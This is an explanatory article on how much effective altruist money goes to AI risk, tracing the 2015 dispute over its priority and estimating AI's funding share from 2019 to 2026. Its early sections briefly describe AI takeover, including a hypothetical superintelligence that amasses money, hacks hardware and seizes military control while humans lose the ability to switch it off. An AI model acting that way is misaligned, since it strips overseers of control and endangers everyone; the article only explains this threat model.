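# How much effective altruist money goes to AI risk, and the dispute over whether it should come first

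## Effective altruism, its causes and the fear of an AI takeover

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most, and then act on it, usually with their money or their careers. It has no official definition, but the nearest thing to one comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford. William MacAskill, the philosopher who led the drafting, explained in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) that it imposes no duty to give a set amount because members disagree about how much anyone owes, and because the movement's distinctive question is how much good a given dollar or hour can do. The movement is not tied to a particular cause either, and its focus could easily change, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on its main website. Two members can therefore accept the same definition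 but fund different causes, with one giving to help caged hens and the other to support computer scientists.

### How the movement began

GiveWell, one of effective altruism's main organisations, is older than the movement's name. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld belonged to a group of finance colleagues who were looking for good charities but found little data on them, and in 2007 the two set up GiveWell to do the research full time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, began by considering what his own salary could do. He calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who went on living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures in a lifetime. In November 2009 Ord, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* also records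 that MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, in February 2011.

The two groups wanted a shared legal entity so that they could pay staff, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted on what to call it. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism", and the centre became a registered charity in 2012. Its founders had not meant the name for public use, but the public adopted it.

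Effective altruism had ties from the start to people who worried about AI. Many effective altruists came from the rationality community, which grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members were interested in clear thinking and feared AI systems whose aims differ from human ones. Funding for AI risk came later, and until 2014 GiveWell funded only global health and development.

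### How members compare causes

A cause area is a broad problem that donors can choose to fund. Effective altruists compare cause areas by asking how large the problem is (scale), how little money and work it already receives (neglectedness), and how much progress additional effort would make (tractability). Neglectedness is the least obvious of these criteria. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* justifies it by diminishing returns, because the first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities and later arrivals achieve less with more effort.

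Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's largest funder, used lead poisoning as an example when it announced its present name. Lead contributes to around a million deaths a year, about as many as malaria, but philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1% of what malaria received. Progress was also clearly possible. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the food safety authority stepped in, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

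The three answers combine into a rough formula:

good done by an extra dollar ≈ scale × tractability ÷ money already spent

Tractability here means the fraction of a problem that would be solved by increasing spending by a given proportion, such as doubling it. Doubling the philanthropic effort against lead cost $10–15 million. Doubling the effort against malaria would have cost more than a hundred times as much, so the next dollar was better spent on lead unless malaria was far more tractable.

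Lead suits the test because laboratories can measure it in blood. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that progress on other goals, such as reducing the chance of a bioterrorism catastrophe, is so hard to measure that formal cost-effectiveness calculations for individual grants are less useful to its staff. For those goals, staff rely instead on intermediate goals and rank grants by judgement. AI risk is similarly hard to measure, since nobody can count averted takeovers the way they can count mosquito nets, and much of the disagreement over how highly to prioritise AI stems from this difficulty.

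Effective altruists mostly fund a few causes. In global health, a typical grant buys insecticide-treated bednets, which on GiveWell's figures save a child's life for about $5,500. Money for farmed animals pays campaigners who press large companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Pandemic grants support policy research, for example at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. AI grants mostly pay researchers who study how to keep advanced systems under control and policy specialists who work on the rules for them. Some money also funds the movement's own local groups, conferences and career advice. Funders often put AI, pandemics and some smaller items under one budget heading, global catastrophic risk, which means a risk of harm on a worldwide scale. Counting everything under that heading as AI spending overstates AI's share.

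Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed over $8 billion in grants since 2014. Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. GiveWell recommends health and development charities and steers donations to them. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises panels that advise Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make, mainly for AI work. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put that year's expected total at $34.92 million.

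### What an AI takeover would be

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. In the most extreme case, humanity dies out. The fear begins with the alignment problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems keep furthering human values once their abilities equal or exceed those of people. If companies built such systems without solving this problem, humans would have about as much say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs, according to *Effective altruism in depth*. Humans destroyed chimpanzees' forests without hating them, and AI systems could likewise harm humans without malice.

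An AI takeover differs from most of what people fear about AI because it requires that people lose the ability to correct the machines or switch them off. Misuse is harmful because the system obeys its user, such as a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen or a small elite that wants to hold on to power. Job losses require only that a machine do the work more cheaply, and the employer still controls it. Bias means that a system treats some groups unfairly, for instance when it sorts job applications.

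Funders do not divide their budgets along these lines. They usually label grants "AI safety", which covers research, policy and training work meant to prevent any kind of severe harm from advanced AI, including a takeover. The same project may guard against both a rogue system and a person who misuses AI.

Many effective altruists who fear an AI takeover are longtermists, meaning they think improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They reason that most people who will ever live may live in that future, so anything that ruins it would harm far more people than are alive today.

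The fear of an AI takeover does not depend on longtermism, though longtermism raises the stakes enormously. Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born may still want to prevent their own death and the deaths of some eight billion others. If they put the chance of extinction by AI at one in a hundred, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, all among people now living. The case for spending money on AI risk depends on that probability and on whether money can lower it.

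### The quarrel of 2015

The dispute over AI's place in the movement first became public after the EA Global conference, held on a Google campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Elon Musk spoke, and a panel on AI risk was one of the main events. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended and wrote about it in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He credited the movement with saving lives and with taking the suffering of farmed animals seriously. But he thought a movement that in the beginning "was mostly about fighting global poverty" was turning into one that funded computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with AI risk. Matthews suspected self-interest, because a very white, very male movement full of technology workers had concluded that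 the way to save the world was to do computer science.

The "rounding error" came from an expected value calculation, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives, if people settle other solar systems and learn to run minds on computers. Almost any probability of saving that many lives has a far higher expected value than everything a malaria charity can do. Matthews answered that people were making the probabilities up. If $1,000 given to an AI charity cuts the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation; if it cuts the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves a ten-trillionth of one life, and nobody could tell which figure was right. He added, in a passage that the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reproduces, that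 such logic could defend just about anything, including paying a wizard who promises to avert the end of the world. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) thought it was quite easy to tell that a research grant has a better chance of success than 10⁻⁶⁵. To show how small that number is, he described an event about that unlikely, in which a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb strike the same researcher within moments of one another, a presidential election between Trump and Sanders ends in an exact tie, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander was right about the number, but with 10⁵² lives at stake, a gift that changed the odds by only 10⁻⁴⁰ would still save a trillion people in expectation. The assumed population is so large that any believable probability would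 favor the gift, which is close to what bothered Matthews in the first place. Alexander called the argument philosophically shaky and maintained that the AI risk movement seldom used it, but Matthews had heard it at the conference as the common response.

Ryan Carey made the more promising argument in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, which was that the odds are not tiny, so the case doesn't depend on Pascal's mugging. Researchers at the time gave even odds of human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050, and a superintelligent system might quietly amass money, hack hardware and seize control of military devices. Carey compared the chance of making a difference to that of a volunteer in an American presidential campaign, who has perhaps one chance in 100,000 to one in 10 million of swinging the result, yet no one calls volunteering a philosophical trick. If one person's work against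 extinction has one chance in 10 million of succeeding, and only the eight billion people alive now are counted, the expected saving is 800 lives, which is a respectable result for a career but far below 10³⁵.

Carey was less convincing in saying that people who are uncertain should put their guesses closer to 50%. That may be sensible when guessing whether dangerous AI is possible, but it doesn't help estimate how much the next researcher, or the next $1,000, would reduce the danger.

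Other replies disputed that people focused on AI were taking over the movement. Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that this group was a minority, though one worth hearing, and that dismissing the suffering of the poor was "not defensible". They pointed to GiveWell, Giving What We Can and other groups that still worked mainly on poverty.

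Alexander gave figures in a second post, *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015). Of 813 effective altruists in the movement's latest survey, 77 had given to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main AI risk charity on the list, and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. AI risk came fifth among ten areas of concern. Of about thirty events on the conference programme, one was explicitly about AI and two more were about existential risk, the broader category of threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. Alexander estimated that the world spent $50 billion a year on global poverty and less than $5 million on AI risk, so people who called for donations to AI risk were asking for it to get more than one ten-thousandth of the money. He suggested that people who had never seen AI risk treated as equal to other causes mistook equal treatment for dominance.

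The estimate for AI may have been too low, since GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) recorded a $10 million gift from Musk for research grants. But the same page put the annual budgets of the two best-known institutes at about $1 million each, and no plausible correction would bring funding for AI close to funding for poverty.

The survey supports Alexander less firmly. It listed AI risk, other existential risks and the far future as separate causes, which lowered the ranking of each. By the EA Forum's count, 54% of respondents supported at least one of the three, compared with 71% for global poverty. Alexander warned that the sites concerned with AI had publicised the survey best, so the 54% is probably too high. A commenter using the name Jiro objected that "taking over" describes a direction, and that a small share can be growing fast. Alexander replied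 that he would bet on a decline, but admitted that one year's survey could not show a trend. The proportion of members who put AI and the long-term future first rose slightly over the following years. Matthews's view also shifted, and by 2026 he was writing that *The AI people have been right a lot*.

In much of the exchange, the two sides did not answer each other because they were arguing about different questions. Alexander counted how much effective altruist money AI was getting, while Carey argued about how much it deserved, which did not depend on whether AI already had half the money or none of it. Matthews had complained about both, and members of the movement have continued to do so.

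## How much of the money goes to AI

In 2015 Alexander had only a survey of donors. Later counts of the money itself show AI's share rising from about a tenth in 2019 to about a fifth in 2024 and a quarter in 2025. Global health received more than AI in each of those years. AI's share will probably exceed a third in 2026.

| Year | Money moved | Global health | All global catastrophic risk | AI alone |
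|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $416 million | 44% | 22% | 10% |
| 2024 | $1.2 billion | 50% | 20% | about 20% (estimate) |
| 2025 | $2 billion | 50% | 30% | about 25% (estimate) |
| 2026 | $4.1 billion (scenario) | about 50% | about 41% | about 37% |

"Money moved" means the donations that organisations make, or steer to charities they recommend, in a year. Only the 2019 figure for AI's share comes from a published table. The others are estimates, because most counts give only a total for catastrophic risk, and because the largest funder publishes many of its AI grants late or not at all. The 2024 row looks impossible because it leaves nothing for pandemics, but its last two columns come from different sources, which seem to categorise money for training AI safety researchers differently.

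### Todd's table for 2019

Ben Todd made the 2019 estimate in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* Global health got $185 million of the $416 million, farmed animals $55 million, biosecurity $41 million and AI $40 million. Most of the rest went to American policy, scientific research and the movement itself. Together, AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks ($11 million) got $92 million, or 22%, which is the figure to compare with later counts of catastrophic risk funding.

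Open Philanthropy's grants made up about $260 million of the total, based on its grants database. Todd averaged the grants over 2017 to 2019 because Open Philanthropy often commits three or more years of funding at once, so a single year's figure can greatly overstate or understate a cause's funding. He then added $80 million that other donors had given to GiveWell's recommended charities, and another $20 million because GiveWell thought its own figure was too low.

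The figures for smaller donors were much less reliable. Todd guessed that they gave $30 million to long-term causes and to the movement, and he divided this sum among causes based on his impressions. The guess matters little for AI's share, which would still have been only 16% even if these donors had given twice as much and all the extra had gone to AI.

### From FTX to 2024

Funding after 2019 is harder to reconstruct. *Historical EA funding data* (Rubens, 2025) combines the grants databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, a group of funds that pool individual donations. It also includes yearly totals from Animal Charity Evaluators and adjusts all the figures for inflation.

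His list of sources does not include the FTX Future Fund, which is a serious gap for 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues financed the fund. It opened in February 2022, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other long-term causes. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and some grantees never received the money they expected. Any series without the fund understates both what long-term causes received in 2022 and how far their funding fell afterwards.

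Without FTX, the balance between causes hardly moved. A reader of Rubens's figures calculated that between 2022 and 2024 grants fell by 9% for global health, 13% for long-term causes and existential risk, and 23% for animals. Funding for AI still grew within the long-term category. Rubens looked quickly at the long-term grants from Open Philanthropy alone and found more money for AI than in the previous five years or so, and about the same for other risks.

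Rubens first concluded that effective altruist funding had been falling since 2022 and that AI was squeezing global health. He dropped the first conclusion after readers pointed out gaps in his data. He had estimated GiveWell's 2025 total by doubling its grants from the first half of the year, which put it $155 million below the $350 million GiveWell expected. Another reader reported that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risk. When Rubens added better figures for both organizations, and for Founders Pledge and Longview, the overall decline disappeared. GiveWell's funding now looked steady, though it was not keeping pace with the total.

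Giving What We Can provides a wider count from its survey of the organisations that raise and direct this money. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025) put the total at about $1.1 billion in 2023 and $1.2 billion in 2024 in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*. They estimated that roughly 50% of the 2024 money went to global health, 20% to catastrophic risk, 10% to "meta" charities (which support other charities or recruit people to a cause), 7% to animals and 6% to climate change.

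The memo's figure for catastrophic risk is probably too low. It estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about 20% of some $650 million, or $130 million, to catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI alone that year and $30 million to biosecurity, which together make 30% of the $650 million. The difference is most likely due to "fieldbuilding", which means training and recruiting people to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving includes it in the $168 million, while the memo appears to have counted much of it in the 20% that Open Philanthropy gave to meta charities.

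Narrow definitions can make AI's share look even smaller. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that tracks AI safety funding, quotes an estimate that Open Philanthropy had given AI safety $336 million by 2024, or 12% of everything it had donated since 2017. The same estimate puts its AI safety spending in 2023 at only about $46 million. That happens to be the same amount that Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives for technical AI safety alone in 2024, just over a quarter of the $168 million.

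### One year, four denominators

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) found that effective giving organizations moved around $2 billion in 2025, up about 60% from the year before. Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion of it and GiveWell about $490 million. Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their wealth to charity, moved about $180 million. Roughly 50% of the total went to global health, 30% to catastrophic risk, 10% to animals and 5% to climate change.

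Moore also gave the breakdown for Coefficient Giving alone and for the remaining organisations when one or both of the two largest are excluded. Converting the percentages to dollars shows why catastrophic risk can account for half the money or a tenth of it in the same year.

| Whose money | Total | To catastrophic risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving only | $1 billion | $500 million | 50% |
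| Everyone | $2 billion | $600 million | 30% |
| Everyone except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell | $500 million | $100 million | 20% |
| Everyone except Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |

Coefficient Giving supplied about $500 million of the $600 million for catastrophic risk. Leaving it out removes five sixths of that money but only half of the total, so catastrophic risk's share drops from 30% to 10%. Leaving out GiveWell as well removes another $490 million, all of it for global health. The remaining $100 million for catastrophic risk is then 20% of a total of about $500 million.

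The 30% figure is the right measure of AI's share of the movement's money. The 10% figure describes hardly anyone's choices, because it averages GiveWell's zero with the 20% that smaller funders give to AI. The 20% figure is a better guide to the preferences of donors outside the two largest funders, though a few large gifts can change it substantially.

The direction of the trend depends on whether Coefficient Giving is included. Catastrophic risk's share of all the money rose from 20% to 30% between 2024 and 2025, but without Coefficient Giving it fell from 20% to 10%. GiveWell's donations roughly doubled in that year, which explains much of the fall. Some of it may also be because Macroscopic, a Swiss funder of AI work and other causes, appears in the 2024 list but did not report its figures for 2025.

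Moore calculated these shares with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and called the result a rough look. The shares are rounded, mostly to the nearest ten percent, so the 30% could mean anywhere from $500 million to $700 million. The rise from 20% is even less certain, because the 2025 breakdown has no separate line for meta charities, and some of the money counted as meta in 2024 was probably counted under catastrophic risk in 2025. By Coefficient Giving's own figures, AI and biosecurity together rose from 30% to 42% of its giving, a much smaller increase than the rise from 20% to 50% in the two memos.

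### AI on its own

Separating AI from the other risks requires adding up what each funder gave to it. The most complete list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for funding charitable projects, which last updated it on 1 November 2026. Many of the list's figures are guesses based on public information. The third column below adjusts the figures to count only money for AI from funders with clear ties to effective altruism.

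| Funder | Manifund's figure for 2025 ($ million) | Counted as effective altruist AI money ($ million) | Manifund's expectation for 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 351 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 29 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 0 | 20 |
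| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 0 | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 0 | about 10 |
| Total | 566 | 492 | 1,852 |

Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving is the sum of two of Coefficient's public funds, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophic risks, so Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for AI is better. Schmidt Sciences is excluded because it is a general science foundation with no particular tie to effective altruism.

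The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund needs a small correction because the fund does not support only AI. When organisations in its 2025 round are sorted by the work they do, about $29.4 million of the $34.2 million, or 86%, went to AI. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, other catastrophic risks less than $0.2 million, and other areas, such as fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics, the remaining $2.1 million. Several organisations work in more than one field. Counting all of their money as AI funding would raise the AI total to $30.6 million, and counting none of it would lower the total to $28.2 million.

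The adjusted total for 2025 is $492 million, or about 25% of the $2 billion. Adding Coefficient Giving's $65 million for biosecurity brings the total to $557 million, which is consistent with the roughly $600 million that Moore's shares imply for all catastrophic risks.

AI's share of the money ranges from about 22% to 29%, depending on what is counted. The low estimate includes only half of Longview's figure and leaves out Macroscopic, whose $30 million probably includes some money for animals and other causes. The high estimate treats all of Coefficient Giving's spending on catastrophic risk, apart from biosecurity, as spending on AI.

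The same method gives about 20% for 2024. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million in total, of which about $35 million would have gone to AI if AI's share was the same as in 2025. Longview directed a little under $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund has since replaced, gave about $5 million. These AI amounts total nearly $240 million out of $1.2 billion. Including Macroscopic would add one or two percentage points.

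### A scenario for 2026

In March 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Six months later it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. Its largest grant for AI safety so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

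But money for health also rose sharply. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase to $1 billion from the $175 million the organisation had promised seven months earlier. A forecast that includes only the AI money would therefore overstate AI's share. The scenario below includes both and keeps most other giving at its 2025 level.

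| Source of money | Assumption | Total ($ billion) | To AI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | Meets its September forecast | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coefficient Giving, through GiveWell | Gives the full allocation | 1.0 | 0 |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Adds a little to the $150 million of early September | 0.2 | 0 |
| Coefficient Giving, everything else | Same as 2025 | 0.5 | 0 |
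| GiveWell's other donors | Same as 2025 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other AI funders | Give most of what they plan | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All remaining donors | Same as 2025 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | 4.1 | 1.5 |

AI would then receive about 37% of the money. Global health would still receive about half, since the allocation to GiveWell roughly matches the AI budget. Animals, climate change and the smaller items would lose share, though none of them would need to lose any money.

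The weakest assumption is how much other AI funders give. Their plans add up to about $570 million, excluding Schmidt Sciences, the OpenAI Foundation and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that passes on money from Coefficient Giving. Some of the included figures are upper limits and others are fundraising targets, so the scenario uses $500 million. If these funders give only half of that, AI's share is 32%.

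Holding the rest of Coefficient Giving's budget flat is also a simplification. Some of its 2025 health money went through GiveWell and would now be part of the $1 billion. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced increases across its whole health portfolio, so the two errors partly cancel out.

The surge in health funding may not last. Coefficient Giving calls it a one-off that depends on expected future donations. With the original $175 million instead of the $1 billion, AI would receive about 46% of the 2026 total. Whether AI becomes the largest cause in the next few years may therefore depend as much on the health budget as on the AI budget.

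*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. That total does not fit these numbers, because the AI and GiveWell commitments would use up all of it and leave nothing for animals or biosecurity. In the same interview, Berger said that by late August the organisation had spent more than twice as much as in 2025, when it gave over $1 billion. The $2 billion was probably out of date, or it left out commitments that Coefficient Giving will pay in later years.

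### Why the counts disagree

Late publication affects AI more than any other cause. By the autumn of 2026, Coefficient Giving's database listed $240.6 million of AI grants for the year, less than the organisation had committed in August alone. Manifund noted that the database was missing the grant to Resolution and one of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Entries also change after publication. The 2025 total for one of the two funds in Manifund's sum fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

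Commitments that cover several years cause the opposite error. Counting each grant in full in the year of the decision makes AI's share look higher in 2026 than it will once the spending is spread out. The Redwood money is for two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is for three. Todd dealt with this problem in 2019 by averaging, but no one can yet do that for a surge that began in 2026.

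GiveWell is the clearest example of double counting. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its total grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), an EA Forum post, pointed out that the gift is about as large as everything GiveWell expects to grant. Adding GiveWell's grants to Coefficient Giving's would therefore count the same money twice. Moore avoided this by leaving Coefficient Giving's money out of GiveWell's total, and the scenario does the same.

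Removing duplicates can also make the total too low. An earlier version of the spreadsheet that Rubens updated left out every GiveWell grant that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, including the other donors' share. Rubens instead removed the matching grants from Open Philanthropy's data. AI funders have similar overlaps. Dustin Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and is also a donor to Lightcone Commons, a new system in which panels of evaluators advise several donors.

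Even a single organisation's total depends on what one measures. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025, but Moore credits it with $490 million because he counts donations received, some of which had not gone out by the end of the year. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, put Open Philanthropy's annual giving above $750 million, while Moore puts it at about $650 million in each year from 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit* gives a figure of more than $640 million for 2024, which agrees with Moore's.

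Estimates of how much money Longview directed in 2025 differ by more than a factor of two. Moore's memo puts it at about $30 million, a member of Longview's staff wrote that it was over $60 million, and a job advertisement said over $75 million across all causes. Estimates for 2026 also differ. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecast about $350 million for the year by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The disagreement changes AI's share by only one or two percentage points for 2025, but it could matter more for 2026.

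Coefficient Giving says its $351 million covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which may or may not include work on laws and regulation. It has one team for American AI policy and another for AI governance and international policy, and their grants may fall outside that sum. If Moore is right that Coefficient Giving gave about $500 million to catastrophic risk, some $84 million remains after subtracting AI and biosecurity, and this could include those grants. Counting all of it as AI policy gives the 29% at the top of the range for 2025.

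Two newer databases make it easier to look up individual grants, but neither solves these problems. In February 2026 Foerster launched a website that gathers the published grants of the main effective altruist funders (*EA Grants Database*, 2026), and Rubens now sends his readers there for newer data. A script updates it from the funders' own records, so it omits unpublished grants. In August Manifund launched Trace, which covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at the start and $3.5 billion by November. Trace includes rough estimates for funders that do not report (*Announcing Trace*). For example, itemised grants make up only 9% of the $47 million it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Trace does not try to cover animals or other causes fully, so dividing its AI total by its overall total would greatly exaggerate AI's share.

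### Whose money counts

All of these shares depend on which donations count as effective altruist. Todd excluded donors who did not give explicitly under the movement's name, since otherwise he might have had to count billions of dollars for health, pandemics and climate change. He admitted that the boundary was very vague. Moore instead counts any donation to a charity that an impact-focused evaluator has recommended or funded. Only $180 million of the $300 million that Founders Pledge moved in 2025 meets that test.

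AI's share of the money depends partly on whether GiveWell's ordinary donors are counted. Someone who buys bednets on GiveWell's advice may never have heard of effective altruism, or may dislike it. Todd and Moore both include these donors. Leaving out their $490 million raises AI's share of the 2025 money from 25% to about 33%. There is a good case for including them when measuring how much money effective altruist research directs, because GiveWell chose the charities, but their donations are much weaker evidence of what people in the movement think most important.

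Counting the Gates Foundation's giving would lower AI's share. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was about 10% of the foundation's size in 2025, which implies that the foundation gave roughly $10 billion. Including all of that would reduce AI's share to 4%, and including even a tenth would reduce it to about 16%. A reader asked Moore and Hoeijmakers whether at least some of this money belonged in their count, since the foundation also cares about effectiveness. Moore replied that they didn't know how much of it would meet their standard, but hoped to include the part that did.

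The OpenAI Foundation is the hard AI funder to classify. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It reported no AI safety grants for 2025, but Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026 for what the foundation calls AI resilience. The programme includes the safety of AI models, which effective altruists also fund, as well as AI's effects on young people and defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. By November the foundation had not published a list of the grants. Counting the whole $250 million would raise AI's share in the 2026 scenario from 37% to 40%, though the foundation has never described itself as part of the effective altruism movement.

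## Who controls the money and where new money will come from

AI's share of effective altruist money depends mostly on the married couple who are Coefficient Giving's main funders, and on the staff they trust. Coefficient Giving directed $351 million, or 71%, of the roughly $492 million that went to AI in 2025. Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund directed most of the rest, bringing the three organisations' combined share to almost 90%. If Coefficient Giving had sent its AI money to malaria charities instead, AI would have received about 7% of the movement's money that year rather than 25%.

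### From Good Ventures to a grantee

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has no staff of its own. When the couple started giving, about fifteen years ago, most people advised them to follow their passions, Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. They had no fixed ideas about where to give, so the advice was little help, and they turned to GiveWell instead. Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, grew out of that partnership and now investigates applicants and recommends grants.

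Global health was Tuna's main interest for most of those years. When the couple began funding AI safety in 2015, she was glad that someone was working on it but did not fully share her colleagues' sense of urgency. She told Stanford PACS that no single argument changed her mind. She watched AI improve year after year, and she trusted the people closest to the subject. Today's AI budget therefore reflects the judgement of a small staff more than Tuna's own instincts. The donors let the staff set the direction, but they could still withdraw that permission.

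How much of the $351 million came from the couple themselves is not public, but other figures suggest a rough range. Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. If those donors divided their money among causes as the couple did, Moskovitz and Tuna paid for about 57% of all effective altruist AI funding that year. If none of the outside money went to AI, they paid for 71%. The higher figure is probably closer, because there is evidence of outside donors funding other causes. Coefficient Giving said in a statement for Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors over the last few years for global health and wellbeing. The two shared funds that Tuna singled out in her interview aim to reduce lead poisoning and increase economic growth.

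### Larger grants and fewer signatures

In 2026, Coefficient Giving changed its approval process so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. It cites the example of Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Twelve days after their first conversation with him, staff approved an initial $10 million.

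The grants have also grown. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads, nearly equals everything it committed to AI in 2024. That grant and those to Redwood Research and Epoch AI total about $300 million, or about 30% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year. Staff also encourage grantees they trust to ask for more money, including for computing power and higher salaries. Through a new programme, Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving is looking for people who might found AI safety organisations, many of whom it thinks now work at AI companies.

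Coefficient Giving is hurrying because its staff think that AI capable of transforming the world may arrive within a few years, and because they expect a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, when those donors may be looking for somewhere to give. The plan is sensible if the donors come, but if they don't, grantees will have built budgets that only Coefficient Giving can sustain. The FTX bankruptcy showed how losing a large funder can harm grantees.

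When fewer people approve grants, there are also fewer chances to catch a mistake, and applicants have few other places to go. Longview's AI giving came to about $60 million in all of 2025, so a group that Coefficient Giving turned down for a $20 million grant would struggle to find the money elsewhere. In an October 2025 appeal for more AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving conceded that it held a concentrated share of the field's money and asked others to correct its blind spots. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that the organization might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

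### The fortunes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Coefficient Giving expects new donors, many of whom work at Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, an average of $16 billion per founder. A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimated $79 billion using the price from the last private funding round. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the pledge by about $1.35 billion.

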